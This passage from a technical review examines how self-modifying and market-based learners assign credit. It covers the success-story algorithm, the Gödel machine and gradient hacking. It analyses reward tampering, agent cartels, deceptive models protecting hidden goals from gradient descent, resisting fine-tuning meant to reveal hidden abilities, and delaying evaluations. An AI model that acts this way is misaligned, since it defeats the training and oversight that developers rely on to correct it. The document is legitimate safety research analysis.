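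They had more success with a small maze in which two positions look identical but require opposite moves. The agents had one bit of memory to tell the positions apart. After about 1,000 attempts, the system had a working solution, and the population had grown to 1,000 or more and then shrunk to eight agents. All eight bid 100, the full reward, so each roughly broke even. Yet their wealth ranged from about 100 to about 950. Wealth determines which agents can have children, and here it probably reflected old profits more than current usefulness.

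One of the eight agents did work that a better solution would not have needed. It set the memory bit to 1 so that the agent that moved north would run, and another agent then set the bit back to 0. The first agent was necessary only because the condition of the agent that moved north was too narrow. The market correctly rewarded the first agent for its part in that solution but could not detect that the solution was wasteful.

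### Auctions since Hayek

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had proved that the bidding in these markets leads to the best behaviour for the whole system. They used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single auction of this kind, no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to it.

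A chain of such auctions can create money, though. If the top two bids are 100 and 2, the previous owner receives 100 while the new one pays 2, so the auction creates 98 units. The inflated price also makes whatever led to that state look valuable. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues give every agent a clone, so that the two highest bids should match. They prove that honest bidding then produces the best overall behaviour and is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its bid if the others keep theirs. The proof doesn't show that agents will learn to bid this way.

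Their experiments suggest that clones need to be combined with exact conservation, meaning that the previous owner receives only what the new owner actually paid. In one experiment, agents had to move right along a row of six positions to earn a reward of 0.8. Learned bids have some randomness, so a clone's bid does not exactly match the original's. When the previous owner received the highest bid instead, the agent for moving left came to outbid the agent for moving right, even with clones. With exact conservation but no clones, bids fell almost to zero towards the start of the row. Combining the two gave the best results.

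In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models by building a market whose agents are copies of one model with different instructions. Payment works as in Hayek, but each agent's bid stays fixed after its first auction, where it slightly outbids the competition. They found that fixed bids worked better than Holland's proportional bids or bids that the model chose, and they connect this result with Baum's finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

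On a set of mathematics problems, the market's best run raised accuracy from 15.9 to 57.0 percent, but its average was 43.9 percent, below the 51.9 percent scored by a single agent without the market agents' restrictions. On questions about company finances, the full market averaged 52.5 percent and a version without auctions averaged 48.0. Removing the step that revises failed agents cut the average to 26.0, so that step seems to have mattered much more than the auction.

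Their published algorithm gives each new agent starting money without charging a parent, which reopens a loophole that Hayek had closed. They limit the damage by removing any agent that goes bankrupt during a task, restoring the survivors' accounts to their pre-task balances and running the task again. A survivor therefore can't keep money it collected from a newcomer that went broke on that attempt.

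Collusion by a group is harder to prevent. If two agents keep selling control to each other for 10 units, each pays 10 and receives 10, so neither goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues show that payments within a cartel cancel out, so some part of it can survive as long as its dealings with everyone else don't lose money overall. The cartel may even become a monopoly. They tested whether one agent with access to every tool would take over the finance market. Its descendants multiplied briefly and then died out, leaving a single generalist among a growing number of specialists. The experiment did not include colluding agents.

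## Self-modifying programs with guarantees

In the Hayek machine, no agent could change the rules of payment. PSALMs had let agents learn how to assign credit, but Schmidhuber (1994) concedes in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* that his designs of that period lacked a convincing overall method for doing so. He then looked for ways to let a program change how it learns, with some guarantee about the changes it keeps. His success-story algorithm undoes a change unless the rate of reward has risen since. His Gödel machine, from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

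### Changes that set up other changes

In most learning systems, people write the learning algorithm and it stays fixed. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) uses "policy" for everything in a learner that can change, and calls a policy self-modifying if it includes adjustable parts of the learning algorithm.

In one version, the policy is a table of probabilities for choosing a program's instructions. Some instructions do arithmetic or move a robot. Another, IncProb, raises one of the table's probabilities by 15 percent. The table also holds the probabilities of choosing IncProb and each of its targets, so the program can learn when to change itself and which parts to change.

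A change is hard to judge because its benefit may come only through later changes. Suppose that at time 100 a program starts aiming its edits at the instructions that steer a robot. The robot moves no better at first, but at time 400 one of these edits produces a shortcut that doubles the reward. A test at time 200 would have rejected the earlier change, and the shortcut might never have been found. The program also cannot repeat the same period without the change to compare the results. Schmidhuber therefore judges each change by the average reward per unit of time since it was made, which includes the effects of later changes.

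### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, give the algorithm in full. It uses a stack, a list from which the newest entry always comes off first. Before an instruction changes part of the policy, the system saves the old values on the stack. The stack also holds checkpoints, each of which records a time *t* and the total reward *R(t)* up to then. An evaluation works as follows:

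1. If the stack holds no checkpoint, the system adds one for the present moment and the evaluation ends.
2. Otherwise, the system computes the average reward per unit of time since the newest checkpoint. It does the same for the checkpoint before that, or for the program's whole life if there is only one.
3. If the average since the newest checkpoint is higher, the system keeps all the changes, adds a checkpoint for the present moment and ends the evaluation.
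4. If not, the system restores the values it has saved since the newest checkpoint, removes that checkpoint and returns to step 1.

When the evaluation ends, the older checkpoints that survived it, at times *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, satisfy the success-story criterion:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}$$

Suppose that at time 100 the total reward is 40, and that the stack has checkpoints at time 50, when the total was 10, and time 80, when it was 30. The three averages are

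$$\frac{40}{100} = 0.4, \qquad \frac{40-10}{100-50} = 0.6, \qquad \frac{40-30}{100-80} = 0.5$$

The program earned an average of 0.4 units per step over its lifetime, 0.6 since the checkpoint at time 50, and 0.5 since the checkpoint at time 80. The last rate should be the highest, but it is lower than the rate since time 50, so the system undoes the changes made since time 80. It keeps the checkpoint at time 50 because 0.6 is more than 0.4. After time 80 the program was still earning more than its lifetime average, but less than in the previous 30 steps, when it earned 20 units, or 0.67 per step.

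The system can undo any change at a later evaluation. If the program earned nothing more, its average reward at time 200 would be 0.2 both since time 50 and over its whole life, and an evaluation then would lead the system to undo the changes made since time 50 as well. The averages also include time spent on learning and evaluation, so a slow learning method has to earn enough reward to make up for its slowness.

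The guarantee holds in any environment, but Schmidhuber and colleagues don't promise that the program will find the best policy or that reward will rise in every period. If no change helps, the stack may end up empty.

The evaluation procedure is fixed. Schmidhuber calls it an "unmodifiable top-level credit assignment strategy", and the programs in his 1994 experiments could neither write to the stack nor read its entries. A rule like H59 also could not add its name to a list of discoverers, because the algorithm keeps no such list and gives every change since a checkpoint the same credit.

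### Mazes, functions and keys

The 1997 maze experiments used agents that could sense only whether the squares ahead, to the left and to the right were free. The experiments started with Levin search, which tests candidate programs and gives each one time in proportion to its probability. By itself, Levin search solved a maze with 952 free squares in about 97 million steps. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, needed only about 0.7 million steps when it could tell every square apart, but without this ability it failed to solve the maze in a billion steps.

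Schmidhuber and colleagues added the success-story algorithm to an adaptive version of Levin search for a series of tasks in a second maze. The agent had to find four goals, then five, six and seven, with ten rounds at each stage. The adaptive search raised the probabilities of the instructions in each successful program. These changes could be too large, and learning from the program that best suited the fifth goal made the sixth harder to find. When too much time passed without new reward, the success-story algorithm undid some of the changes.

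The table gives the number of steps in thousands, with each adaptive method at its best learning rate. "Reset" means the researchers erased what the agent had learned whenever a new stage began.

| Method | First round of all four stages | Entire run |
|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 39,385 | not given |
| Adaptive, reset | 1,600 | 1,670 |
| Adaptive, reset, with success-story algorithm | 984 | 1,050 |
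| Adaptive, no reset | 980 | 1,820 |
| Adaptive, no reset, with success-story algorithm | 671 | 873 |

The algorithm cut the total by 37 percent with resets and by 52 percent without them. In the runs without resets, it ended with 63 changes in force, compared with 996 for the plain adaptive method. It also worked at every learning rate tested, whereas the plain method failed on many goals at high rates. These runs are good evidence that undoing changes helps, but they did not involve a self-modifying policy, because the procedure that adjusted the probabilities was fixed.

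In a third experiment, the program had to learn a series of functions, from *x* + *y* to (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸, and moved on to harder ones as its reward improved. After about 100 million trials, it computed the last function almost perfectly. It had changed itself about 500,000 times, and about 200 of those changes were still in force. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. This comparison favors their method, since random search had to find the hardest function directly while the program could work up to it. They report no run with the same series of functions but without undoing changes, so we can't tell how much the algorithm contributed.

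Schmidhuber had made a more direct comparison in 1994, on a small maze. With self-modification switched off, the program took an average of 12,637 steps to reach the goal. With it on, the average was about 80 by the end of a billion-step run.

In the most complex task, two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other. They were rewarded only when one of them reached the goal, which earned that agent 5 and the other 3. Schmidhuber reports in his slides *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms* that an attempt took 300,000 steps at first and 5,000 after learning.

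Later tests were less favourable. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) compared several learners in ten difficult mazes. The plain self-modifying policy ended at about 2 percent of the best possible reward rate, while a deep Q-learning network with memory reached about 40 percent. A hybrid, in which a self-modifying policy decided when to train and consult such a network, reached 40 to 50 percent, but its difference from the network alone was not statistically significant.

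A small reimplementation, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, applied the undoing rule to an ordinary gradient method in a maze whose goal moved three times. Over ten runs, the agent reached the goal in 83 percent of its late attempts with the rule and 70 percent without it. An agent that started from scratch for each new goal reached it in 100 percent. Keeping old knowledge had little benefit in such a small maze.

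### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm can evaluate a change only after making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that must prove a change will help before making it. Schmidhuber named the program after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary reinforcement learner, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software (including the searcher), the environment as far as anyone knows it, and a utility function. The utility might be the expected sum of all future rewards. The searcher runs many short programs that each construct a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. It is looking for a proof that

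$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the current software and go on searching})$$

Once it finds one, the machine hands control to the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the rewrite can't change the memory reserved for the hardware, which holds the clock and the incoming data.

A proof doesn't have to calculate either utility. If a rewrite would double the speed of part of the searcher and take a negligible fraction of the machine's lifetime to install, it may be easy to prove that the machine would benefit. Schmidhuber also describes an environment that rewards pressing a lever. If the initial solver begins with a long setup phase that earns no reward, a short proof can show that the machine should skip the setup and start pressing.

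His optimality theorem assumes that the utility function can be written down formally and that the axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The option of waiting already includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. If waiting were the better choice, the claim that switching has higher utility would be false, and the machine could not prove it. The utility of switching also includes the effects of all later rewrites, so the machine needs no separate test for changes that set up other changes.

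Consistency is too weak an assumption for a real machine. Axioms can be consistent and still be wrong about the hardware or the environment, in which case the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. If the axioms were inconsistent, it could prove that every rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic version would have to reason about the probability that its statements are true.

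### Would a change that corrupts the measurement survive?

The success-story algorithm would accept a change that leads a program to trip its own reward sensor. The program in the worked example had 40 units at time 100. If it now makes such a change and tripping the sensor adds 5 units per step, its total reaches 140 by time 120. The average since time 100 is 5, so the change passes its evaluation.

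Then suppose another change happens to stop the tampering, and the program goes back to earning a legitimate reward of 0.6 per step. By time 140 the total is 152. The average since time 120 is 0.6, compared with 2.8 since time 100. The algorithm therefore undoes the repair and brings back the tampering, because the rule that protects useful changes also protects corrupt ones that have survived.

Undoing a change restores only the policy. Schmidhuber points out that the algorithm can't reverse a program's effects on the world, so a sensor the program had jammed would stay jammed. The function-learning program had no instruction for altering its total reward, so that experiment did not test what happens when a program can tamper with its reward.

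The Gödel machine can't simply switch to a bogus utility function with huge rewards because, as Schmidhuber explains, it would first have to prove that the switch is useful by its present utility function. But if the present function adds up incoming reward signals, taking control of their source is useful by that function. If the axioms describe an opportunity to do so, the machine may be able to prove that it should rewrite itself to take it, and the theorem would show that the decision is optimal.

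Schmidhuber discusses a similar case, in which the machine gets the most reward by endlessly repeating, as fast as possible, one action that stimulates a pleasure centre. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments "uninteresting", but they would include any environment where the machine can seize the reward channel.

The initial solver might learn to tamper even if the axioms left out the opportunity to do so, because the machine has to prove that its rewrites are useful but not that the solver's ordinary actions are.

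Others have studied this problem in idealized agents. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) cites a 2011 analysis by Orseau and Ring that found both reward hacking and self-termination in self-modifying agents. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) examines how an optimal agent's changes to itself depend on how it values the future. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that even if a system never modifies its goals, its true score can fall because of the gap between a proxy and the real objective.

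### Choosing when to be evaluated

In the success-story algorithm, the design that Demski discusses, the policy influences when the system evaluates it. A reward may arrive long after the change that led to it, and two changes may be useful together but harmful separately. So the program can make a sequence of changes, and the system doesn't evaluate the policy until the program ends the sequence with an instruction called EndSelfMod. In the 1997 version, EndSelfMod also sets how many rewards must arrive before the next evaluation. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that such sequences can "temporarily protect the learner from performance evaluations".

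The protection has limits. The clock keeps running, so a program that earns little while it waits lowers its own average. Every instruction also keeps a small minimum probability, so the program will eventually end any sequence of changes. But because the 1997 version measures the wait in rewards instead of steps, a change that stops all reward also postpones its own evaluation until the program's remaining randomness happens to earn something.

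Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, writes that the system learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. Longer waits alone would not show this, because a program might also drift into long waits that only protect bad changes. The function-learning experiment can't test the claim because the researchers fixed the wait at five rewards.

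### Luck that looks like progress

Suppose a program earns 0.2 per step for 50 steps, then makes a change that has no effect. Its expected reward over the next 30 steps is 6 units, but by luck it earns 7. At step 80, its average reward is 0.23 since the change and 0.21 over its whole life, so the useless change survives. Then a good change raises the reward to 0.8 per step. At step 100, the average is 0.33 over the program's whole life, 0.46 since the useless change and 0.8 since the good one. The useless change now looks well established, because its average includes the higher reward that followed the good change. A slightly harmful change could survive in the same way.

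Schmidhuber accepts that a harmful change can survive but doesn't think this is a disaster. Such a change typically survives because later, useful changes have more than made up for it, and the program can still reverse it with further changes.

In the 2019 mazes, the number of surviving changes jumped at the end of a run because the algorithm had tested the latest ones only a few times. The count of surviving changes therefore overstates how many are useful. cybertronai's reimplementation had the opposite problem of discarding changes that might have been useful later. Each time the goal moved, reward fell and the algorithm undid nearly everything the agent had learned. The reimplementation had to give every change at least 200 steps before testing it.

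### The price of proof

A Gödel machine with true axioms would not adopt a rewrite because of a lucky result, but it has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove. Some true statements have no proof in a given set of axioms, and Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which the machine never finds a provable rewrite. He replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong about engineering, where people often adopt improvements that they have tested but could not prove.

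Even when a proof exists, the search may take far too long. Schmidhuber shows that his initial searcher is as fast as any other up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. The searcher gives each proof-generating program time in proportion to its initial probability. A program of 50 instructions from a set of 20 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵, so finding its proof could take around 10⁶⁵ times as long as running the program. The machine can switch to a faster searcher only after the slow one has found a proof that it should.

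Better theorem provers would shorten the search, but someone would still have to write axioms that describe a noisy environment and a large learned program accurately enough to prove that a change is an improvement. Schmidhuber's paper contains no experiments and leaves open which theorems a practical machine should start with.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. A system that tries 1,000 useless changes and wrongly accepts 5 percent of them will adopt 50, so their method limits the risk of error for the whole series of changes and gives each decision a share of that risk. Their numerical and synthetic experiments showed a trade-off between accepting bad changes, missing good ones and doing more testing. The method deals with luck much better than the success-story algorithm does, but it still tests changes against a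 specified evaluation objective, so a change that corrupts the evaluation could pass. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.

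## Whether parts of a trained network can steer their own updates

Schmidhuber's programs changed themselves with explicit instructions such as IncProb. A neural network trained by gradient descent has no such instructions, but its weights still affect the updates they receive, because backpropagation uses the current weights to compute every update. This influence is usually harmless, but researchers disagree about whether a network could use it to stop gradient descent from changing something, such as a goal the network has learned.

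### Credit inside backpropagation

Consider a neuron *j* in a hidden layer. It multiplies its inputs *x* by its incoming weights *w*, adds the results into a total *z*, applies a fixed function φ to that total, and sends the output on through its outgoing weights *v*. Let δₖ be the rate at which the loss changes with the input to neuron *k* in the next layer. The gradient for an incoming weight is then

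$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = x_i\,\varphi'(z_j)\sum_k v_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

If a neuron's outgoing weights double and everything else stays the same, its credit doubles too. This credit is correct, because a neuron with larger outgoing weights has more effect on the output.

An early advantage can still last. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple model in which each unit contributes the product of one incoming and one outgoing weight, and the contributions must add up to 1. Suppose both weights start at 0.1 in one unit and 0.2 in another, so the units contribute 0.01 and 0.04. Ordinary gradient descent (in very small steps) multiplies both contributions by the same factor until they reach 0.2 and 0.8, where the loss is zero. If both units always received the same amount of credit, the loss would also reach zero, but the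 contributions would be about 0.43 and 0.57.

Sager and colleagues then tested whether the way credit is distributed determines which neurons a real network uses. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 31, as on a clock with 31 hours. These networks "grok", meaning that they first memorize the training examples and only much later get new ones right. To measure how evenly a layer's neurons share the work, they took the size of each neuron's outgoing weights and divided the square of the average size by the average squared size. This ratio is 1 when all neurons' outgoing weights are the same size and 1/*n* when only one of *n* neurons has any. With backpropagation and Adam, the ratio was about 0.60, and about 84 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused. When they gave every neuron the same amount of credit, the ratio rose to 0.99, while accuracy on new examples fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

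Since credit depends on outgoing weights, the two could match without credit having caused anything. To break the link, the researchers drew up a list of credit sizes and assigned them to the neurons at random at the start of each run. At every step they rescaled each neuron's gradient to fit its assigned size, without changing its direction or the layer's total. The outgoing weights followed the assigned credit closely:

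| Evenness of the assigned credit | Evenness of the outgoing weights after training |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.637 |
| 0.70 | 0.727 |
| 0.80 | 0.815 |
| 0.90 | 0.902 |
| 1.00 | 0.990 |

Another test kept the uneven credit sizes of ordinary training but shuffled them among the neurons at every step. The result was 0.992, so uneven credit concentrates the work only if the same neurons keep getting most of the credit.

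The cause was weight decay, a term in the update that pulls every weight towards zero. A neuron that receives little credit relative to this pull falls out of use. Adjusting only the decay for each neuron gave 0.993. Equalizing the credit but scaling each neuron's decay by the same factor gave 0.574, about the same as in ordinary training.

How much this matters depends on the optimizer. In a language model with 30 million parameters, trained using Adam with this kind of decay, 24 percent of the units in certain layers were nearly unused. Balancing the decay cut that to 1.3 percent. With AdamW, a common variant that applies decay separately from the gradient, only 0.9 percent were nearly unused even without balancing.

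Uneven credit isn't clearly bad for the network either. Networks that concentrated the work in fewer neurons were harmed more when the researchers deleted neurons at random, but they learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for networks that spread the work evenly. Much of that advantage came from the nearly unused neurons, which were free to learn something new.

### The gradient hacking hypothesis

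Evan Hubinger described a much more worrying possibility in a 2019 post, *Gradient hacking*, which predates Ngo's posts on the subject. He imagines a model that has learned a goal different from the training objective and performs well in training only to avoid correction. Such a model might check whether its goal is intact and fail badly if it isn't. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would supposedly leave the goal alone. The model would never need to actually fail for this to work, and if it did, gradient descent would probably remove the check.

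Hubinger was especially concerned about cases where developers could inspect a model's reasoning only once, at the end of training. By then the model might have steered its training towards a successor that behaves just as badly without any detectable deceptive reasoning. Hubinger proposed inspecting the model throughout training.

The check doesn't work as described, because gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) points out that a sharp rise in the loss a short distance away doesn't affect that slope. It also reports that Hubinger no longer endorsed the example by November 2022. The post argues further that a tiny increase and a tiny decrease in the same weight cannot both make a model worse. That isn't quite right, because at a smooth minimum the slope is zero and the loss rises in both directions.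 A model might therefore try to protect its goal by making the loss rise smoothly around the current weights, instead of sharply a short distance away.

*Thoughts on gradient hacking* (Ngo, 2021) considers two ways a model might fail on purpose in order to stop gradient descent from increasing a trait that improves its score. If the model fails completely once the trait passes a threshold, nothing discourages the increase until a step crosses the threshold, after which the trait bounces back and forth. If the model instead fails a little more as the trait grows, the trait settles where the penalty for failing balances the benefit. But the model is then failing all the time, so gradient descent will push against whatever causes the failures and may weaken the model's commitment to failing or its ability to notice the change.

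### A guard that wears down

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Let θ be the weight that gradient descent is trying to move from 0 to 1, and let *g* be a guard that adds a penalty when θ moves away from 0:

$$L = (\theta-1)^2 + g\,\theta^2$$

The two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = 2(\theta-1) + 2g\theta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \theta^2$$

If *g* stayed at 1, θ would settle at 0.5, where the benefit and the penalty balance. But gradient descent also lowers *g* whenever θ isn't zero. The guard *g* can't fall below zero, because a negative value would turn the penalty into a bonus and push θ past 1. The table starts from θ = 0 and *g* = 1, with a step size of 0.1.

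| Step | θ without the guard | θ with the guard | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 |

The guard holds θ near 0.5 for a while and then weakens. It increases the time θ takes to reach 0.9 from 11 steps to 33, but doesn't prevent the change. It has no effect on the first step, however large *g* is, because the penalty is flat at θ = 0. It can oppose the change only after θ has moved, and by then the penalty is raising the loss, so gradient descent reduces *g*.

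Hubinger replies, in a passage Ngo quotes in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, that a deceptive model would have almost perfect loss. Training would then not push the goal in any particular direction, and the guard would only have to resist random drift. The toy case partly supports this. Without the (θ−1)² term, and with noise that keeps θ about 0.01 away from zero, the gradient for *g* is only 0.0001. At the same step size, the guard would last about 100,000 steps.

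Ngo doubts that near-perfect loss is realistic, because advanced systems will have to learn from environments too complex to master and developers can keep setting harder tasks. Weight decay is another problem for Hubinger's reply. A guard that almost never affects the loss receives almost no credit, and Sager and colleagues found that neurons with little credit relative to their decay fall out of use. Weight decay could therefore erode a guard even if it were never triggered, though this is only an inference, because their networks contained no guards.

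### Delays may be enough

In *Gradient hacking* (2022), Ngo accepts that gradient descent will eventually remove the decision to hack unless the model is at a local optimum, where every small change makes the loss worse. Ngo expects local optima to be rare because large networks can improve in so many directions. But a temporary effect could matter if it lasted until the model was deployed or became capable enough to misbehave in other ways. If training in the toy case stopped after 15 steps, θ would be 0.57 with the guard and 0.96 without it.

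How long a guard lasts depends on how strongly gradient descent acts on it. If *g* learned a tenth as fast as θ, it would last more than 200 steps. Ngo suggests that something similar could happen in a large model if the decision to hack came from general reasoning and knowledge of the world. The weights behind that reasoning might be hard to change, so training could alter the weights the hack targeted much more than the ones that produced the decision.

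Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* identifies very flat regions of the loss as another source of delay. In such a region, gradient descent might remove a gradient hacker so slowly that it lasts for the entire training run. For example, if the loss is ½*cw*² and *c* is one millionth, a million steps at a learning rate of 0.1 shrink *w* by only about 10 percent. An optimizer that corrects for curvature would remove the gradient hacker much faster, so Conjecture argues that better optimizers also make training safer in this respect.

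### Attempts to build an example

In 2021, members of EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to hand-design a network that would hack its own gradient. *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, Leo Gao's summary of their discussion, describes a network with an honest part that does the assigned task and a malicious part that pursues another goal. An enforcement mechanism worsens the network's output unless the malicious part does well at its goal, so gradient descent should improve the malicious part.

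This is hard to arrange because the gradient has to pass through the enforcement mechanism and the definition of the goal without changing either. Otherwise, training will switch off the mechanism or make the goal easier until it is trivial.

The group considered several forms of protection. A fixed part of the architecture might happen to provide it, but not in every kind of network. A staircase-shaped function blocks the gradient because its slope is zero on each step, but it wasn't clear that a network could learn one and keep it. Other parts of the network might come to depend on the protected part and hold it in place, but they might also change it to fit their own functions. Multiplying the protected part's output by zero would shield it, but it would then have no effect.

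A similar trade-off applies to ordinary neurons. When a neuron's total input is negative, the popular ReLU function outputs zero and has zero slope. The neuron's incoming weights then get no gradient from that example, but the neuron also contributes nothing to the network's answer.

In the comments, one reader proposed having two copies of the malicious logic, each sufficient by itself. Changing either copy would make no difference, so neither should receive a gradient. The reply was a short proof. Suppose that a smooth function *C*(*f*₁, *f*₂) combines the two outputs, and that neither copy gets a gradient when they agree. Then

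$$\frac{d}{dx}C(x,x) = \frac{\partial C}{\partial f_1} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial f_2} = 0$$

So *C* has the same value whatever the two copies agree on, and they can't influence the network by agreeing. The reader replied that the copies don't need a dedicated function to combine them, and the exchange didn't settle the matter.

The group neither built a working example nor proved that none exists. In a follow-up, EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, Gao questioned the framing of gradient hacking as a network making its own output worse to influence gradient descent. The failed attempt is only modest evidence that gradient hacking is impossible, since the group tried to build one particular design, but it does show that a gradient hacker needs much more than a wish to protect its goal.

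Some later work considers whether language models could resist fine-tuning. Developers may fine-tune a model on correct answers to find out whether it has been hiding dangerous abilities, and the test would fail if the model could resist. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that current models would find this hard. Its evidence comes from research on tamper resistance, where developers try to make models that fine-tuning can't easily alter.

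In tests, language models with prompts describing unwanted reinforcement learning have sometimes acted to resist it. It is much less clear whether this happens in ordinary training. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (Starlight, 2026) develops a hypothesis from a writer known as Janus about Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that often explains its own good motives. Training may have reinforced those motives along with the text that expressed them, which would have made similar text more likely later. Starlight thinks this was probably unintentional. If the hypothesis is right, the model influenced its own credit assignment but did not necessarily hijack it. The evidence is mostly the finished model's writing, which can't show what caused its character. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to train similar models with and without such text.

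### Code that shields itself in evolution

Shielding is much easier to find in evolutionary search. Genetic programming copies the better programs in a population and swaps random pieces of code between them, a step known as crossover. In 1995, Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf described how such programs fill up with inactive code, such as an instruction that adds zero to a number. Crossover usually damages a working program, but it does no harm if it replaces only inactive code. They estimated a program's share of the next generation, *P*′, from its present share *P* as

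$$P' \approx P\,\frac{f}{\bar f}\left(1 - p_c\,\frac{C_e}{C_a}\,p_d\right)$$

Here *f* is the program's fitness and *f̄* the population's average. *C*ₑ is the amount of working code, *C*ₐ is the total amount of code, *p*_c is the chance of crossover, and *p*_d is the chance that crossover in working code does damage.

Suppose two equally good programs each have 20 working instructions, and one also has 80 inactive instructions. If half of copies undergo crossover, and crossover ruins a program whenever it lands in working code, 50 percent of the short program's copies stay intact, compared with 90 percent of the long one's. After ten generations, the long program is about 350 times as common as the short one, although the extra code never improved its answers. Researchers have since proposed other reasons for the growth of inactive code, so protection from crossover may be only part of the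 explanation.

Idle neurons would not protect a network from gradient descent in this way. A random edit that lands on inactive code misses the working code, but gradient descent computes a separate update for every weight. Adding a thousand idle neurons does not change the gradients of the working ones, and weight decay tends to shrink the idle ones.

Genes can also spread while harming the organism. Elmore's *Genes did misalignment first* describes meiotic drive by a group of mouse genes, the t haplotype, which in effect poisons sperm that lack it and protects sperm that carry it. If a male has 50 sperm of each kind and the poison kills 40 of the unprotected ones, the t haplotype is in 50 of the 60 survivors, or 83 percent, even though the male has lost 40 percent of his sperm. Sperm with the t haplotype also swim badly, but the haplotype still spreads because it removes so many competing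 sperm.

Selection permits this because a gene's success depends on how many copies it leaves relative to its rivals, so it can gain by harming the whole organism if its rivals lose more. In gradient descent, a network's weights don't compete to leave copies. Each weight's update depends on how that weight affects the loss of the whole network, so the gradient acts against a part that raises the loss. This is why the guard in the toy case wore down. Gradient descent can still leave a harmful part alone if its effect on the training loss is zero or too small to matter in the time available.

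Organisms have a defence, recombination, for which Elmore sees no direct equivalent in gradient descent. Recombination shuffles genes between generations, so a gene may not keep the same partners and usually does best by helping to build a healthy organism. The t haplotype escapes this because part of its chromosome is reversed, which keeps the poison and the antidote together. A commenter suggested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, as a defence against gradient hackers because it would disrupt communication among their parts, but worried that it could also encourage them to develop backup copies. Sager and colleagues found that dropout spread the work across more neurons, but they didn't test it against anything that resisted training.

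Elmore distinguishes a model that plans to protect its goal from a circuit that persists because training fails to rewrite it. Elmore expects the second kind to be more common where backpropagation doesn't reach the whole model, or where disturbing the circuit would raise the loss. Adding selection to gradient descent gives such circuits another way to persist, because population-based training copies a successful network whole, including any parts that gradient descent has not yet removed.

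## Meta-learning that rewards changing one's own training conditions

Adding an outer selection loop to gradient descent can also change how a learner treats its surroundings, even when the loss or reward stays the same. Krueger and colleagues showed this in 2020 with learners that behaved as intended until the researchers added the loop.

### Predicting badly to make later predictions easier

In the prediction test, the learner has no inputs and guesses two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², except when the learner's last guess for the second number was above 0.5. In that case the first number is exactly 0, so a guess of 0 has no error.

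The loss is the squared error. A learner that always guesses 0 and 0 has an expected loss of σ² + 1 per step. If it guesses 0 and just over 0.5 instead, the expected loss is 1 + 0.25. The worse second guess adds 0.25 to the current loss and removes σ² from the next step's loss, so it is worth making whenever σ² is more than 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent cannot learn this, because the gradient for the second guess reflects only the present error, which is smallest at 0.

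### A dilemma against one's past self

The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Compared with cooperating, defecting earns the agent 1/2 more on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one, but 1 less on the next step.

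The inner loop uses REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded actions more likely. Its discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, is 0, so the agent learns only from the current step's reward. Such an agent should have no incentive to change its future conditions, so Krueger and colleagues want it to defect. Cooperation fails the test, even though it earns more in the long run. A failure shows that the training method has revealed an incentive, but the behaviour may be harmless.

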